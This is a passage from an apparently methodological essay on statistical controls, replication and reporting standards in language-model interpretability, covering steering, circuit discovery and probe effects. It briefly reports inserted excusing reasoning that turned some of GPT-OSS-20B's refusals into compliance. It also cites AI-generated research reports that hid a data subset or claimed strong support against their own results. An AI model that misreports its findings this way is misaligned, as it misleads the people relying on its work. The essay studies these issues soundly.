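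This threshold was 0.26 in OLMo-3 but 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B, where even a direction that lay mostly inside the moral space would have looked like a random one. Qwen's threshold was so high because a single dimension held 59% of the variance. A random direction with Qwen's covariance has a component of |z|√0.59 along that dimension, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a length of about √0.41 across all the others. In 5% of draws, |z| exceeds 1.96, and the cosine with the dominant dimension then exceeds 0.92. This matches the published threshold if the moral space contains that dimension.

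Llama-3.1-8B had a dominant dimension with 32% of the variance, but its threshold for the projection was only 0.36, perhaps because its moral space overlapped less with that dimension. When Reblitz-Richardson compared pairs of directions by their cosine, however, the threshold was 0.90 in Llama and 0.995 in Qwen. Researchers who saw only the conclusion that a direction was "not distinguishable from random" would not know that the threshold was too high for any direction to pass.

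Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to rescale every dimension to the same variance and recompute both the measured directions and the random ones. The rescaling should use activations from the same kind of prompt and token position, excluding the tokens that produce the extreme values. As a second check, researchers can remove each dimension that holds more than 5% of the variance. In OLMo-3, which had no dominant dimension, rescaling did not change the conclusion, as expected.

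The two remedies can give opposite results. In one test, the refusal direction's projection onto the moral space was 0.20 after rescaling, higher than the control directions' 0.10. After the dominant dimensions were removed, its projection was 0.21, lower than the controls' 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment of the null model can settle such a case, and that researchers should measure at a different token position or with a different prompt format.

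### Positive controls

A positive control tests a measurement on a case where the effect should appear, to show whether the measurement can detect it. As a positive control in OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson measured how far each of a set of moral directions known to be related projected onto the space spanned by the others. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse, these projections were 0.40 to 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557 from random directions.

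Related moral directions thus looked no more related than random ones. This happened because activations at this token vary in few dimensions, with a participation ratio of 14.7. By a rule of thumb, a random direction then typically has a projection of about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, onto a three-dimensional space, which is about what the related directions had. No single dimension dominated, and rescaling lowered the threshold only to 0.52. Without the positive control, a low projection for refusal would have looked like evidence that refusal has nothing to do with morality, but this measurement can't show that a relationship is absent.

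A test can also miss an effect when the outcome is hard to change in the cases tested. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that excused a harmful request, and none of seven refusals turned into compliance, while reasoning that condemned harmless requests turned compliance into refusal every time. The model refused these harmful requests very firmly, and zero out of seven is compatible with a true rate of up to about 43%, so the results didn't establish that the model could only be pushed toward refusing. A series of stronger excuses turned six of ten refusals into compliance, and five of ten in a later repetition.

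The psychologist Joe Hilgard proposed using positive controls to detect implausibly large effects. An experiment had reported that after three days of violent video games, players' hostile expectations differed from those of a comparison group by about 3.5 standard deviations, nearly twice the difference in height between men and women. Hilgard ran what he calls a maximal positive control, a manipulation so direct that it should produce about the largest effect the measure can show. Its effect was large but only half the size of the original, which suggested a serious error in the original study.

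The original researchers objected that the control was not maximal. Hilgard's participants watched about two minutes of recorded gameplay in one session, whereas the original participants had played for 20 minutes a day. This is a real weakness of the method, since it can show that an effect is implausible only if everyone agrees that the control is the stronger manipulation.

This is easier to arrange with language models, because researchers can tell a model what to do. In the questionnaire about shortcuts, the urgent wording raised the score by 0.2 points, with a d of 4. If an instruction to answer as someone who always takes shortcuts raised it by 3 points, the urgent wording would have about a fifteenth of the instruction's effect. The comparison should use points rather than d, because the standard deviation may differ between the two experiments.

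### Surface wording

A random network shows how well a probe can perform using only the wording of the prompts. Researchers can also test the effect of wording by changing the words, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* did in January 2026. Earlier papers had looked for reasoning features by finding those that are more active in step-by-step reasoning than in other text. But step-by-step reasoning also has its own vocabulary, including words like "wait" and "let", so a feature could respond to the words alone.

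The researchers began with the same kind of search. They took 1,000 texts from a reasoning dataset and 1,000 from a general collection, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by d and kept the top 100. Across fourteen combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the average d of these features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043.

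For each feature, they next found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried several methods, including placing three tokens at the start of the text, scattering them through it, replacing random words with them, and inserting short phrases or tokens with their usual preceding context. They classified each feature by the largest effect any method produced.

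Inserting tokens made between 45% and 90% of the features in each configuration significantly more active, with a d of at least 0.2. This criterion is lenient because 0.2 is a small effect and using the best of several methods gives each feature more chances to reach it. But about 44% of the 1,400 features reached a d of 0.8, according to the published counts. The average effect of inserting tokens ranged from 0.521 to 1.471, so a few words often changed a feature's activation about as much as the presence of reasoning did. This comparison is approximate because the two effects are based on different standard deviations.

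About a quarter of the features did not respond to inserted tokens. The researchers tested up to 20 of these in each configuration, 248 in all, with the help of another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. It received the feature's top tokens and examples of reasoning that activated it, and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- Text without reasoning that fits the hypothesis. It counted if it activated the feature to more than half of the maximum in the original reasoning examples.
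- Paraphrases of the reasoning examples that keep their meaning. They counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

The process ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early after three successes of each kind. Gemini then classified each feature using all the evidence. It classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features and 236 as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook explanations.

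This is strong evidence that the usual search doesn't isolate reasoning, but the count of zero depends partly on a strict standard. To count as genuine, a feature had to stay inactive on every imitation and active on every paraphrase, while Gemini had many attempts to find exceptions. Running the same procedure on a feature for something simple, such as French text, would help show whether any feature can pass. The researchers also limit their conclusion to single features. A model could spread its representation of reasoning over many features, or a feature could combine a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning.

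They offer a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might favor verbal cues. Training penalizes these networks for every active feature. In a simplified model, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each component of the activation and sets small components to zero. Suppose a cue has a strength of 1 in a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning has the same total strength spread over 100 directions, typically about 0.1 in each. Subtracting 0.2 reduces the cue to 0.8, which preserves 64% of its squared strength but only about 1% of the squared strength of the rest. The calculation assumes an ideal set of directions, so it shows how the bias could arise but doesn't prove that the bias explains the experiments.

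The chess study shows that surface patterns can also make a comparison with known facts misleading. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, sparse autoencoder features still reconstructed it with a score of 0.52. Shi and colleagues report that the score fell to 0.01 when they left out pieces on their starting squares, so most of it came from pieces that had not yet moved. Even in a network with random weights, a probe scored 0.89 at predicting whether a player could still castle (a move of king and rook that is unavailable once either has moved), because the length and format of the transcript were enough for a good guess.

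In the urgency study, the researchers could write neutral prompts that contain the word "deadline", such as a passage on the history of newspaper publishing, and urgent prompts that contain none of the usual words, such as "The guests are at the door and the oven is still cold." They would have much better evidence for a representation of urgency if the urgent prompts still scored higher than the neutral ones. If the scores depended on the vocabulary instead, the d of 2.0 would reflect differences in wording.

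### Whether the model uses the direction

A direction can pass all these tests without affecting the model's behavior. The activations might contain information about urgency that a probe can find but the rest of the network doesn't use. Researchers can test whether the direction affects behavior by steering along it.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found a case where a direction that separated two languages also controlled which language the model wrote in. For each layer of seven models, Srivastav calculated the principal components of activations from parallel sentences in two languages and kept the component with the largest absolute d between the languages. He then pushed the activations along that component while the model generated text. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English toward Chinese at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output's characters Chinese, compared with 2.7%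 for a push of the same size in a random direction.

That push was five times the average distance between the two languages, so it moved the activations well beyond where ordinary Chinese text lies. A push equal to the average distance also worked when Srivastav steered the same model from Spanish to Chinese at layer 20, giving complete control with little repetition.

The random directions in this experiment were uniform, which makes them an easy comparison for the reason given above. Contrastive activation addition, a steering method that builds its direction from contrasting examples, is a harder one. Its direction, like the principal component, comes from differences between the two languages. With pushes of equal size, the principal component switched English output to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for contrastive activation addition.

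Removing a direction tests whether the model's output depends on it. When Srivastav deleted the language component from Qwen's activations as it wrote Chinese, deletion in the early and middle layers hardly changed the output, but deletion at the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 17.6%. Pushing along a direction can therefore change the language even if the model can do without that direction, perhaps because other directions carry the same information.

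Control over the language is also weak evidence that the text is good. On 200 multiple-choice science questions, moderate steering made Qwen reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%, mostly because some answers had the wrong format. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report the opposite outcome. They studied the realization effect, a finding from economics that people take more risks after a paper loss than after a settled one. They fitted a difference-in-means direction between open and settled outcomes in Gemma 3 4B, using 756 prompt pairs. The settled version scored higher along this direction in 91% of another 756 pairs and in 93% of 28 pairs written by a different model.

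They then steered Gemma along this direction while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change was zero for both choices at every steering strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered toward "settled", but also rose by 12 francs when they steered the other way. If the direction controlled risk-taking, steering in opposite ways should have had opposite effects.

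A positive control weakens this result. When Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma directly whether each outcome was settled, steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and accuracy stayed near 50% with or without steering. Steering hardly changed Gemma's judgment of the property it was meant to alter, so we can't tell whether Gemma ignores that property when it takes risks. Walsh and Barkett regard this control as diagnostic only, partly because some prompts contained the instruction twice. They also tested only one layer.

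Another possible explanation is that the push was too weak. If the published projections use a direction of length 1, the largest push of 150 was about as large as the average gap between the two versions of the wager prompts (137), but only about a third of the gap in the validation prompts (413). Walsh and Barkett argue that even a weak push should have produced a reversal in the negative direction. But a model that answers in round numbers might not change its answer until the push passes some threshold.

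Steering can greatly change a probe's output with little effect on the model's behavior, so applying a probe to the altered activations isn't enough to check a steering experiment. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) give an example in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*. They studied three speech recognition models that make more errors for some groups of speakers, and pushed the activations for one group toward those of a group with fewer errors. In Wav2Vec2, they pushed the activations for recordings of men along a direction taken from a probe for the speaker's sex. At the next layer, the share that a probe classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%, while the word error rate went from 36.76% to 36.88%, a change too small to distinguish from noise.

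Such a shift is close to guaranteed, because the steering direction follows the weights of a probe much like the one that measures the shift. In this case, the shift had also almost disappeared by the final layer, where the share classified as female was 40.6% with steering and 39.7% without. In Whisper, the effect of similar steering lasted, with 96.5% of recordings still classified as female at the last layer, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 percentage points.

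The largest improvement in Bourrel and colleagues' 22 follow-up experiments was 0.68 points, for Spanish speakers in a third model, HuBERT. The probe had shifted much less there, from 2.8% to 47.2%. This improvement closed less than a tenth of the gap between Spanish and English speakers and came from only 36 recordings. They had picked these 22 settings from a wider search, so the winner's curse probably inflates even these small gains.

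They recommend that future studies include placebo directions of the same length as the real one. Random directions show how much any disturbance of that size changes the output. Directions fitted to shuffled labels show how much of a change the fitting procedure can produce by itself, and directions between two random halves of one group show the effect of ordinary variation within that group. Reversing the real direction should reverse its effect.

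Comparison with random directions can overturn a result. In an earlier experiment, Reblitz-Richardson pushed Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for harmfulness, and 23% of its replies switched between complying and refusing. A follow-up on 100 requests compared the harmfulness direction with 20 random directions of the same length. This time the harmfulness direction switched no replies, although it consistently moved the model's preference toward the safe answer. The random directions weakened the model's preferences in general, and the most disruptive one switched well over half of the replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing. The share of switched replies therefore mostly measured how easily the model could be disturbed, while the consistent movement toward safe answers was specific to the harmfulness direction.

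The steering test in the reasoning-feature study needs the same control. Amplifying three of the top features in Gemma-3-12B lowered its accuracy on difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Without a comparison to a random direction of the same length, a drop like this could mean that the model relies on the feature or only that a change of that size disrupts the model.

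## How much findings change between analysts, datasets and models

The controls in the previous section all come from the lab that made the original measurement. A second lab studying the same question will write different code, make different choices and perhaps use a different model, any of which can change the result.

### Three ways to repeat a study

Researchers use the word "replication" for at least three checks. A second lab can rerun the original code on the original data to see whether they produce the published numbers. It can analyze the same data with other defensible choices, such as another layer, pooling rule or denominator for d, to see how much the finding depends on the analyst. Or it can test the claim on new prompts or new models to see how far the finding extends.

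A large held-out d usually replicates on new prompts of the same kind. If the urgency study finds a d of 2.0 with 100 prompts per condition, a repeat with the same number of new prompts, written in the same way, should give a d within about 0.5 of that 95% of the time and is practically certain to be statistically significant. If the true d were 0.3, a repeat with the same number of prompts would be significant only about 56% of the time.

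The size of d doesn't predict whether the code will run or give the same numbers, because a programming error can produce a d of any size. Different analytic choices usually won't reverse the direction of a large difference, but they may change its standardized size. In the urgency study, for example, d ranged from 0.3 for single tokens to about 4.5 for the paired value.

A d from one model can't be used to estimate how much d varies between models, since every prompt went through the same network. Suppose researchers measured d in ten models and found an average of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0 between models. The 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 1.3 to 2.7, but the 95% prediction interval for an eleventh model would run from about −0.4 to 4.4. Testing more prompts on the same ten models would hardly narrow the prediction interval.

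These predictions come from statistical reasoning. No published study seems to have tested whether large effects in interpretability replicate more often than small ones.

### Seventy teams and one brain-imaging dataset

The best-known study of how much findings vary between analysts is the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study, which Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published in 2020. The organizers scanned 108 people as they decided whether to accept gambles. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, they gave 70 teams the raw scans and an optional preprocessed version, and asked them nine yes-or-no questions, each about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to a feature of the task. No two teams analyzed the data in the same way.

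*The Failure of Blobology*, a critical commentary, lists the share of teams that answered yes to each question. The share was 84% for one question, between 22% and 37% for five others, and about 6% for the least supported ones. Two randomly chosen teams would disagree 47% of the time at a share of 37%, close to the maximum of 50% for a yes-or-no question, and 11% of the time at a share of 6%.

The teams agreed much more before they applied a significance threshold. Each team submitted a map of its test statistics across the brain, and a large cluster of these maps were strongly correlated with one another. *Go Figure* argues that people who cite the study usually leave this out and present the study only as evidence of high variability. A threshold can turn a small difference into opposite answers, as when the cut-off is 3.1 and two teams have statistics of 3.0 and 3.2.

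Thresholds don't explain all disagreements between analysts. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams tested one social science hypothesis on the same data. About a quarter of their estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs did not explain the differences. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the analysis features that the organizers could identify accounted for only 2.6% of the variance, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

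Analysts may agree more when an effect is well established. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 groups or individuals analyzed brain recordings made with near-infrared light. At least 80% agreed on five of seven hypotheses about groups of people, and they generally agreed less where earlier evidence was weak or inconsistent. Strong effects may appear across different analyses, but the analysts may also have known which answer to expect.

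Interpretability researchers do not appear to have run a many-analyst project. If 70 teams received the urgency prompts and an open model, the pattern might be the reverse of the one in brain imaging. Nearly all the teams would probably agree that the two conditions differ, but report values of d ranging from 0.3 to 4.5. The organizers would therefore need each team's score for every prompt to calculate d in the same way for everyone.

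### A grid of 15,840 circuit analyses

One researcher can approximate such a project by running every combination of a set of reasonable choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did this for circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network responsible for a behavior. The study used GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, 12 other blocks, and 32,491 connections, or edges, that carry information between its parts. A circuit is a subset of these edges. The behavior was completing a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The correct completion is "Mary".

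Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score the edges, what to substitute for the signal on a removed edge, how to measure a circuit's performance and which prompts to sample. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale preregistered the plan. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. Fewer than half of these (7,561) produced a circuit that met the preset threshold and so yielded a claim.

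A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, such as "early layers, distributed". Mahale chose this format because the EU AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems work, and two auditors of the same system should reach compatible conclusions. The two statements differed in 73.2% of all pairs of specifications. The most common statement (41% of the total) was that the behavior came from a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) was that it came from a sparse circuit in the late layers.

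In the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the edges found in either circuit were in both. The mean overlap was 14%, about 45 times what random circuits of typical size would share, so agreement can be far above chance and still be poor.

Much of the disagreement between statements came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits with equal numbers of edges, 27.1% of pairs still produced different statements about which layers were responsible. This average includes the largest circuits, which make up about 40% of the same-size pairs and always produced the same statement. Among circuits of up to 2,000 edges, about 45% of same-size pairs differed, based on the published counts.

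Circuit size also distorted the comparison with random circuits. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, 27.5% of discovered pairs disagreed on average, compared with 42.3% of random pairs. Pooling all sizes reversed the order, with 73.2% of discovered pairs disagreeing against 67.7% of random pairs of matching sizes, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component and so always gives the same statement. The fixed-size result also depended on the number of edges. Discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones up to 200 edges, but less consistent from 500 to 2,000 edges, where the random circuits gave almost no variety.

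Agreeing on one choice in advance would help only a little. When all the analyses used the same performance metric, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed, and fixing any other single choice left at least 70% of pairs in disagreement.

The 73.2% figure is not the chance that two real analysts would disagree, because the grid gives every combination equal weight, while analysts tend to use default settings and copy each other's methods. The threshold also removed combinations unevenly, so one metric, comprehensiveness, accounts for 52% of the surviving analyses instead of the planned 25%. The study covers only one small model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a repeat on another model, Pythia-160M, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

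### Different circuits with the same function

Two months earlier, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that two circuits can differ in structure and still do the same thing. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control condition. For each of five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits per condition, or 75 in total.

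Circuits from different token-frequency bands shared 37% to 76% of their edges, depending on the model. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 1 to 3 percentage points more, so most of the variation also appeared when the researchers repeated the extraction within one band. The incomplete overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that models process rare and common tokens differently.

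The researchers then tested what the differing edges do by adding the edges found in only one band to the core of edges common to all five conditions and measuring the gain in accuracy on every band. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked. As a positive control, they trained small networks to use two different rules, and the same methods detected the difference.

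The d for the small advantage on an edge's own band varies within a single paper. For Pythia-1.4B, one table gives 0.26 and another gives 0.71, although the mean gains are identical. Dividing the difference of 0.023 by the pooled standard deviation gives 0.71, so the other value presumably has a different denominator. The d also depended on how the researchers removed edges. In Pythia-1B, it was 0.24 when they replaced signals with those from an altered prompt, 0.56 with average signals, and −0.14 with zeros, which also reduced accuracy to near chance.

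Mahale considers this argument the strongest objection to the grid study. To test it, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. The pairs agreed on 60% of examples, but nearly all of this agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

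This test provides less evidence than it appears to. The smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, which is close to chance, so their answers would not agree beyond chance. Larger circuits reached 95% accuracy, but kappa stayed below 0.05. At that accuracy, kappa mostly measures whether two circuits make the same rare mistakes. Two circuits could share a mechanism and still make different mistakes because each lacks different minor edges.

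Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. Circuits this accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, so these figures don't settle the question either. The researchers' case therefore depends on the transfer tests, which show that edges found with one kind of input are useful for the others.

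Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input and kept the discovery method fixed, while Mahale changed the method. Nearly all of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy, but Mahale included many circuits that could not do the task. A grid limited to accurate circuits, with transfer tests between them, would show whether different methods also find interchangeable circuits.

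### Where the variance comes from

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced the instability through each stage of circuit discovery. The first stage scores how much each edge matters for one prompt by replacing the edge's signal and measuring the change in output. In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact scores typically had a standard deviation of about half their mean. Because exact scores are slow to compute, most researchers approximate them, and the approximate scores often had a standard deviation larger than their mean.

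An exact score with this spread has d = 2, meaning that its mean is two standard deviations from zero. With 100 prompts, the average would be 20 standard errors from zero, so the edge would clearly have an effect. But a circuit includes only the edges that score above a cut-off, and many edges have similar scores, so small differences determine which ones are included. The circuit can therefore be unstable even if each edge has a large effect.

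Next, Méloux and colleagues changed the data and repeated the whole procedure on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, and circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers:

| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.56 | 0.44 |
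| New datasets from a broader set | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Resampling the dataset changed the circuits more than paraphrasing the prompts did, which suggests that a circuit can depend heavily on which examples are in the dataset. The comparison is not exact, because only two of the three tasks had paraphrased prompts. Circuits were also less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

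Finally, the researchers kept the data fixed and varied the method. In the instruction-trained Llama model, they compared the circuits from seven configurations with the most typical circuit among them. On the task with John and Mary, the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and the overlap fell as low as 0.071, where a circuit of six edges and one of nine had one edge in common. None of the seven circuits matched the full model's answers on more than 31% of prompts. The low overlap shows that the method gave unstable results in this case, but it does not show that the model has several good circuits for the task.

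More data would reduce sampling variance but would not remove the differences between methods, because two methods that measure different things can converge on different circuits.

### Three steering methods on up to 36 models

Most steering papers test only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

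The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favoring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. The original paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues found that its calculation skipped a step that turns scores into probabilities. The original paper reported that DoLa raised Llama 7B's result on one measure of truthfulness from 0.41 to 0.64, but the corrected value was 0.52.

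The researchers then tried DoLa on ten models from seven families. When each model had to pick the one true answer to a question, DoLa raised accuracy in two models, left it unchanged in five and lowered it in three, even with the best settings for each model. The gain in Llama 7B was real, but it did not predict the results in Llama 2 or Llama 3.

The other two methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. Given five pairs of words and their opposites, a model can usually continue the pattern. A function vector or task vector summarizes the activations from such examples, and researchers insert it while the model processes a prompt without any. Da Silva and colleagues tested 11 tasks and counted how often the vector recovered the performance that the model achieved with five examples:

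| Method | At least half recovered | At least 90% recovered | Fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The percentages refer to combinations of model and task. They are probably optimistic, because the researchers took the best result over all layers, and the tests of function vectors used only 50 word pairs per task. Even so, function vectors never reached half of the five-example performance in about a quarter of the combinations.

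Da Silva and colleagues checked whether properties such as the number of layers, the type of attention and the size of the vocabulary might explain the failures, but found no clear pattern. A lab can't yet predict from a model's design whether one of these methods will work, so it has to test the method on each model.

### Rerunning the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that checks interpretability research. The agent reads the plan and the code, reruns the experiments and repeats the study in a fresh session without seeing the report. It also tests whether the findings extend to new models or data. The researchers applied it to 30 projects, ten written by humans and 20 produced by AI agents. Half of the AI-produced projects were attempts to replicate known results.

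More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure in coherence, which covers whether the conclusions match the evidence. Many execution failures came from missing packages, models that would not load and arrays of the wrong shape. The most common consistency problem was a lack of significance tests or other measures of uncertainty.

An AI-generated report on how a model predicts acronyms gave a correlation of 0.66, but a rerun gave 0.72. The original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. With 20 examples, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.13, so the two values don't conflict statistically, but a reader who assumed 0.66 came from the full dataset would have trusted it too much. Another AI-generated report said its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit whose measured performance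 was −4.2% of the full model's. The human projects had problems too, including a notebook that would not open and missing code for two published analyses.

One failed check was enough to count against a project, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs of the evaluating agent, so these rates don't mean that 90% of interpretability findings are wrong. AI agents also produced most of the projects, so the overall rates are weak evidence about published papers. Human reviewers agreed with more than 80% of the evaluating agent's judgments, but all three reviewers were among the paper's authors, and each project had only one reviewer.

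Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, asked three AI systems to test the central claims of 16 papers, nearly all on interpretability, without giving them the papers or their code. Human experts scored the best system between 83% and 92% on data use, design, execution and analysis. These scores measure how reliably the system did the work, not how many of the 16 claims held up.

Such systems could make a many-analyst project much cheaper. But 70 copies of one AI system would tend to prefer the same methods and make the same mistakes, so they would not count as 70 independent analysts. They may also have memorized the published answer. Bai and colleagues suspect this is why some of the AI-generated reports endorsed well-known conclusions that their own results contradicted.

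## What to report so that another lab can check the effect

Suppose the paper on the urgency study reported its main result as "d = 9.1 at layer 18" and nothing more. A second lab that found a d of 1.7 with its own prompts couldn't tell whether it had failed to replicate the effect or had calculated something else. The 9.1 might come from averaging over many tokens, dividing by the standard deviation of paired differences, fitting the direction to the prompts used to test it, or choosing the layer with the largest d out of 32. Readers can tell which of these apply only if the paper describes the method.

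### The minimum

Ten items would expose most of the errors that inflate d or make it look more certain than it is:

| What to report | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Unit of analysis and number of independent units | Counting tokens, or prompts from one template, as independent observations |
| Token positions and pooling rule | Mistaking the effect of more averaging for a stronger effect |
| Formula for d, including the denominator | Reading a paired or combined-scale value as an ordinary d |
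| Mean and standard deviation of each condition, in raw units | A tiny difference divided by a tinier spread |
| Which data served to fit the direction, to choose the layer or feature, and to measure d | In-sample effects and circular analysis |
| Number of candidates tried, including abandoned runs | The winner's curse and uncounted tests |
| Held-out d, with an interval clustered by independent unit | Inflated estimates and intervals that are too narrow |
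| The same procedure applied to at least one named null model | Effects that come from wording or architecture |
| Model version, prompts, sampling settings, seeds and code | Results that nobody can rerun |
| One score per prompt, labeled by condition and cluster | Arithmetic errors and undisclosed subsets |

The first eight items fit into a paragraph and a small table. The last is a file of 200 rows, and it may be the most useful item because another lab can use it to recalculate d with any denominator and count the correctly ordered pairs directly. The file can also reveal omissions, as in the acronym study, where a file with only 20 rows would have shown the undisclosed subset that Bai and colleagues found.

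Readers can understand a raw difference in questionnaire scores because it is a number of points. A raw difference in projections is harder to interpret because a projection has no natural unit, and activations grow from layer to layer, so raw values from different layers aren't comparable. In one published paper, a measure of fragility differed between late and early layers by a factor of 7 to 15. When Reblitz-Richardson later corrected for the typical size of the activations at each layer, the factor fell to about 2. Authors can avoid this problem by scaling the direction to length 1 and reporting the typical length of an activation at that layer alongside the raw difference. They can also compare the difference with the effect of a manipulation that readers understand, such as adding "This is extremely urgent" to the neutral prompts.

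Authors should count as a candidate every layer, position, pooling rule, feature and prompt set whose result they looked at. If they are unsure of the number, they should overestimate it. The largest effect expected by chance grows slowly with the number of candidates, so overcounting changes it little.

### Worth adding

After searching over layers, a lab can publish the results for every layer with almost no extra work. It can just as easily report the standard deviation of single-token scores, which other labs can use to work out what d would be for a different number of tokens.

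Under Reblitz-Richardson's checklist, researchers place each measurement on a ladder that runs from a floor through a matched null to a positive control, and confirm in each new setting that the controls still work as intended. If they find no effect, they also report the minimum detectable effect. With 100 prompts per condition, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.40 at p < 0.05. A null result from such a study is good evidence against a d of 1 but weak evidence against a d of 0.2.

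Researchers can often do this calculation with data they have saved. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, a ratio of two effects had a confidence interval from −2.3 to 4.9. The model already refused nearly all the relevant requests, so the effect in the denominator had no room to vary, and more prompts would not have narrowed the interval. The saved data showed this before anyone did a larger run.

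Testing a second model and a second set of prompts, preferably written by someone else, takes the most work. A paper needs these results only if it claims that the effect holds beyond the original model and prompts.

### The bare result rewritten

All the numbers in this example are invented. The researchers had trained a weakly regularized probe on their 200 prompts and measured d on the same prompts, which gave 9.1. To complete the result, they write another 200 prompts on 20 new topics, with five urgent and five neutral prompts per topic. They use only the first set to choose the layer and pooling rule, and then score the new prompts once. Their statement could read:

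> Each prompt's score is its average activation over all 200 tokens at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), projected onto an urgency direction of length 1. The mean score was 5.9 (SD 1.3) for 100 urgent test prompts and 3.8 (SD 1.1) for 100 neutral ones. Dividing the difference of 2.1 by the pooled standard deviation of the prompt scores gives d = 1.74, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 2.2 (from resampling the 20 topics). Single-token scores have a standard deviation of 8.0 within each condition. The direction comes from a logistic-regression probe trained on 200 other prompts. Cross-validation on those prompts selected the layer and pooling rule from 96 combinations. In-sample d was 9.1, and 20 probes trained on shuffled labels gave in-sample values from 8.2 to 9.3. Held-out d was between 1.5 and 1.8 at every layer from 12 to 25. Repeating the whole procedure on 20 copies of the network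 with random weights gave held-out values from 1.1 to 1.5, with a mean of 1.3. The repository contains the prompts, scores, code, seeds and exact model version.

The d of 9.1 is within the range for shuffled labels, so by itself it was no evidence that urgency affected the activations. The held-out d of 1.74 is good evidence that it did. However, random networks reach 1.3 on average, so much of the separation doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

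A second lab could recompute several things from the statement alone, without running the model:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is d with the neutral prompts' standard deviation as the denominator? | 2.1 / 1.1 | 1.91 |
| What is it on the combined scale, as in the word embedding test? | 1.74 / √(1 + 1.74²/4) | 1.31 |
| How often does an urgent prompt outscore a neutral one? | Φ(1.74/√2) | 89% |
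| What would the interval be if the topics didn't matter? | Standard formula, 100 prompts per condition | 1.42 to 2.07 |
| What d should a lab expect if it averages ten tokens? | Averaging formula, with ρ = 0.018 | 0.77 |
| How unusual is the result among random networks? | 1 / (20 + 1) | p = 0.048 |

The ten-token value assumes that the difference is the same for every token. With the file of scores, the lab could also do the second and third calculations directly, without assuming normal distributions.

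The second lab can also use the statement to predict the result of a new study. If the lab writes the same number of prompts on another 20 topics, its d should fall between about 1.1 and 2.4 in 95% of cases. A value of 1.5 would be a successful replication, although it would look like a clear failure next to 9.1.

### What existing guidelines ask for

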